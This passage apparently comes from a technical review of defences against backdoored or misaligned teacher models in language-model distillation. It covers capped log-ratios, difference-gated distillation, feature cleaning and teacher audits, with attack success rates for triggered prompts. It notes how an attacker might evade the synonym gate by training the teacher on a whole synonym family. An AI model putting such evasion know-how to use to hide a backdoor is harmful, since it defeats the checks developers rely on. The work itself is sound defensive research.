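A stays first with any cap below about 7. If the cap is below about 3.7, C gets less in the capped pool than the 0.28 it gets in the linear pool.

The developer has to cap each teacher's log-ratio before averaging. If the cap of 2 is applied to the average instead, C still reaches 0.71. At that point every token has the same average log-ratio, about −1.5, so the cap never takes effect.

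A tight cap should work well against a backdoor. Suppose a backdoored teacher complies with 85% of triggered requests and four honest teachers comply with 3%. With a cap of 1, the student's probability of starting to comply is about 5%, compared with 19% in the linear pool. But the cap restricts a lone expert just as much. If a mathematics teacher assigns the correct token a probability of 0.9 and the other four assign it 0.05, the student assigns it about 0.08. Capping needs no clean data or knowledge of the trigger, but it protects the student only if other teachers score the same prompt.

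### Why a cap only delays a single teacher

With one teacher, capping the log-ratio slows training but does not change where it ends. The capped log-ratio keeps its sign and reaches zero at the same point, so the student still stops changing only when it matches the teacher.

Luo and colleagues tested this under the name Lazy Defense, which caps the reward for each token the student writes. The cap applies to every prompt, so the developer doesn't need to know which ones contain the trigger. The table shows ASRs for students of the backdoored 3B teacher:

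| Student, poisoning rate and epochs | 16 tokens scored | One token scored | One token, capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, 3%, 8 epochs | 66.1% | 35.7% | 14.0% |
| 3B, 3%, 12 epochs | 73.2% | 67.2% | 47.7% |
| 3B, 5%, 12 epochs | 67.0% | 70.3% | 69.5% |
| 1.5B, 5%, 12 epochs | 91.3% | 18.6% | 1.0% |
| 1.5B, 5%, 16 epochs | 96.1% | 80.4% | 20.2% |

The delay could be enough if the developer stopped training in time, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate (ASR) and so can't tell when to stop. The cap barely affected safety on prompts without the trigger. Luo and colleagues didn't report its effect on ordinary skills.

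Shen and colleagues measured a downside to limiting token losses, using their two honest teachers for tool calls and direct answers. One method, Hard Clip, capped each token's loss at 0.5. Another, Soft Clamp, scaled down any loss that was more than three times the average.

| Method | Unnecessary tool calls | Necessary calls made | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 14.2% | 91.5% | 88.6% |
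| Hard Clip | 11.9% | 89.2% | 88.7% |
| Soft Clamp | 9.0% | 86.5% | 88.7% |

Neither method reduced overall accuracy, but both made the student less likely to call tools, which a developer who checked only overall accuracy would miss.

Some training recipes already contain limits of this kind. *M³OPD-Reasoner* (Nguyen, Phan and colleagues, 2026) sets a floor of −10 on teacher log-probabilities, a probability of about one in 22,000, and ignores any part of a token's loss above 10. The floor alone keeps the loss to about 10, so the second limit should rarely matter. The system sends each prompt to one teacher, but in a logarithmic pool of five, the same floor would lower C only from 0.71 to 0.53. Keeping A first would require a floor of at least one in 2,400.

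### Comparing a teacher with itself

A backdoored teacher changes its behaviour when the trigger appears. Fu and colleagues use that change against it in a method called difference-gated distillation:

1. Look for uncommon words in the prompt, since one of them might be the trigger.
2. Replace them with synonyms, with help from a language model, and check that the prompt still asks for the same thing.
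3. Let the student answer the original prompt.
4. At each token, compute the teacher's probabilities twice, once with the original prompt and once with the rewritten one.
5. If the two distributions differ by more than a threshold, train the student on the one from the rewritten prompt. Otherwise, use the original.

The team measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each distribution from their midpoint. If a teacher complies 90% of the time when the trigger is present and 10% when it is absent, the divergence is 0.37. The team's preferred threshold is 0.0025, about 150 times smaller. When a teacher is evenly split between two tokens, a shift of about seven percentage points crosses the threshold.

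The team compared the method with four older defences, using a Llama 3B teacher and student with the trigger in 2% of prompts. ONION deletes words that make a sentence less fluent. Fine-mixing blends a suspect model's weights with those of a clean model. Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, and clean fine-tuning trains the model further on clean examples.

| Defence | ASR with trigger | Harmful answers without trigger |
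|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2 ± 8.8% | 15.8 ± 13.8% |
| Difference-gated distillation | 15.0 ± 2.5% | 5.0 ± 2.5% |
| ONION | 30.8 ± 8.8% | 21.7 ± 3.8% |
| Fine-mixing | 40.8 ± 6.3% | 23.3 ± 3.8% |
| Fine-pruning | 50.8 ± 8.0% | 25.0 ± 4.3% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 55.0 ± 9.0% | 31.7 ± 5.2% |

Only the gated method lowered the rate of harmful answers both with and without the trigger. ONION narrowed the gap between the two rates by 9 points, compared with 10 for the gated method, but partly because its student gave more harmful answers without the trigger.

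The gate costs some ordinary ability, because harmless synonyms also shift a teacher's probabilities slightly. The table shows ASR at different thresholds, with scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge:

| Threshold | ASR | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 55.7% | 53.2% |
| 0.0025 | 15.0% | 71.3% | 59.8% |
| 0.005 | 24.2% | 73.1% | 61.7% |
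| 0.01 | 31.7% | 75.0% | 62.8% |
| 0.02 | 40.0% | 78.1% | 64.3% |

Moving from the loosest threshold to the preferred one lowers scores by about seven points on IFEval and four on MMLU. The full drop is probably larger, but Fu and colleagues give no scores for an undefended student. The teacher also has to score every response twice.

The method doesn't require other teachers or knowledge of the trigger, but it assumes that the trigger is an uncommon word with harmless synonyms. This held in the tests because the team chose uncommon words as triggers and used a similar synonym procedure to make matching clean prompts, such as one with "map" in place of "atlas". The gate would probably miss De Muri and colleagues' trigger, which combines several common words, and a trigger based on the length of the input. An attacker who knew about the gate could also train the teacher to react to a whole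 family of synonyms, so that the rewritten prompt still set off the backdoor. Fu and colleagues didn't test such an attacker. The gate also wouldn't help against a misaligned teacher, which behaves the same way whether or not the prompt is rewritten.

With several teachers, the developer could apply the gate to each one before combining them. A robust aggregation rule may discard a mathematics teacher for disagreeing with the others, but the gate never compares teachers, so it would leave that teacher's expertise mostly intact. It could also catch a backdoor that every teacher inherited from the same checkpoint. Nobody seems to have tested the gate on several teachers.

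### Robust losses and cleaned features

Earlier defences for image classifiers worked on a teacher's features, the internal activations that some students learn to match. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* that these activations typically varied at least 30% more in backdoored models than in clean ones. Their method, RobustKD, reduces this variance by adding a learned correction to the teacher's features. A second term in the loss uses correctly labelled clean images to keep the corrected features useful for classification.

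In tests with single teachers on four image datasets and two kinds of backdoor, ordinary feature distillation gave students attack success rates (ASRs) of 49–96%, and RobustKD reduced these to 1–11%. The students lost one to six points of accuracy, about 2.5 on average. When the attacker trained the backdoored teacher to keep its variance low, ASR after the defence rose to 13–19%.

Those results may be optimistic because the correction's tuning procedure checks both accuracy and ASR, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure ASR. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that RobustKD's success doesn't extend to students that learn from a teacher's output probabilities. It therefore can't be used unchanged in on-policy distillation.

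A loss can also be robust to ordinary teacher errors without being robust to a hostile teacher. Týbl and Neumann (2026), in *REDistill*, replace forward KL with a power divergence:

D(p, q) = 1/[λ(λ + 1)] × Σ p(v) × {[p(v)/q(v)]^λ − 1}

Here p is the teacher's distribution, q is the student's, and λ is 2/3. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes forward KL. On CIFAR-100, one student's accuracy rose from 77.1% with forward KL to 77.5%, and on ImageNet two students gained 0.3 and 0.9 points. All the teachers were ordinary single models that sometimes made mistakes. The full method also trains on the true labels.

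For several teachers, minimising the weighted sum of these divergences gives a power mean of their probabilities, rescaled to sum to one:

q(v) ∝ [Σ wᵢ pᵢ(v)^(1+λ)]^(1/(1+λ))

With λ = 0, this is the linear pool. A larger λ gives more influence to whichever teacher assigns the token the highest probability. In the five-teacher example, λ = 2/3 gives C a probability of 0.34, compared with 0.28 under the linear pool, so the robust loss does worse without true labels. This agrees with statistical results cited by Týbl and Neumann, in which a smaller λ is more robust when the errors make one class too common.

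### Controlling the transfer set

Keeping the trigger out of the transfer set is probably the easiest protection against many backdoors, since exposure to the trigger strongly affects whether they transfer. A developer can make exposure less likely by collecting new prompts instead of using public ones or prompts that were supplied with the teacher or used to train it. This requires no extra teachers and no knowledge of the trigger, but finding good prompts in a specialist field takes work.

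Word counts could reveal some triggers. Suppose a word appears once per million words of ordinary text. In 10,000 prompts of 20 words each, it should appear about 0.2 times, so 50 appearances would stand out. In a million such prompts, it should appear about 20 times, and 50 triggered prompts would raise the count to about 70. That would stand out much less, since the prompts' subjects will make many harmless words just as common. Finding a trigger made of common words would be much harder because it would require searching for unusual combinations.

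The developer could also give both teacher and student the rewritten prompts from the gated method. Neither model would then receive the suspicious words, and both would respond to the same prompt. This might prevent some of the loss in ability, but Fu and colleagues didn't test it.

### Auditing teachers before use

The developer could also use the gate's comparison to audit the teacher before distillation, by replacing uncommon words one at a time and recording how much each replacement changes the teacher's probabilities. A word whose replacement causes large shifts across many unrelated prompts is a candidate trigger. The audit relies on the same assumption as the gate, but it needn't harm the student, because it can be done without changing the training targets.

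Distillation can be part of an audit. Fu and colleagues cite 2026 work by Shayan Talaei and colleagues on exposing hidden biases in language models through distillation. A student that picks up an odd preference is good evidence of a bad teacher, but a normal student doesn't rule one out, as Clarke and colleagues' German-speaking teacher showed.

An audit for misalignment also has to go beyond the teacher's speciality, for example by asking a mathematics teacher for medical advice.

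### Testing the finished student

A list of candidate triggers makes it practical to test the student too. If a word barely affects the student before distillation but strongly affects it afterwards, as the trigger did with Luo and colleagues' 3B student, distillation almost certainly caused the change.

This test can take little compute if the backdoor is strong. If a word triggers harmful answers 66% of the time, the chance of seeing no harmful answers on ten independent harmful prompts is about 1 in 50,000. Testing 1,000 candidate words would take 10,000 short responses for each position in the prompt. Position matters because some of Sumit and colleagues' students reacted to the trigger only when it was at the end of the prompt.

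To detect a backdoor from a student's activations, a developer still needs to know or suspect the trigger word. Fu and colleagues tracked the difference between a student's activations on triggered and clean prompts, measured along the direction linked to the teacher's backdoor. This difference grew throughout training, along with the gap in behaviour between the two kinds of prompt. But computing it requires pairs of prompts with and without the trigger.
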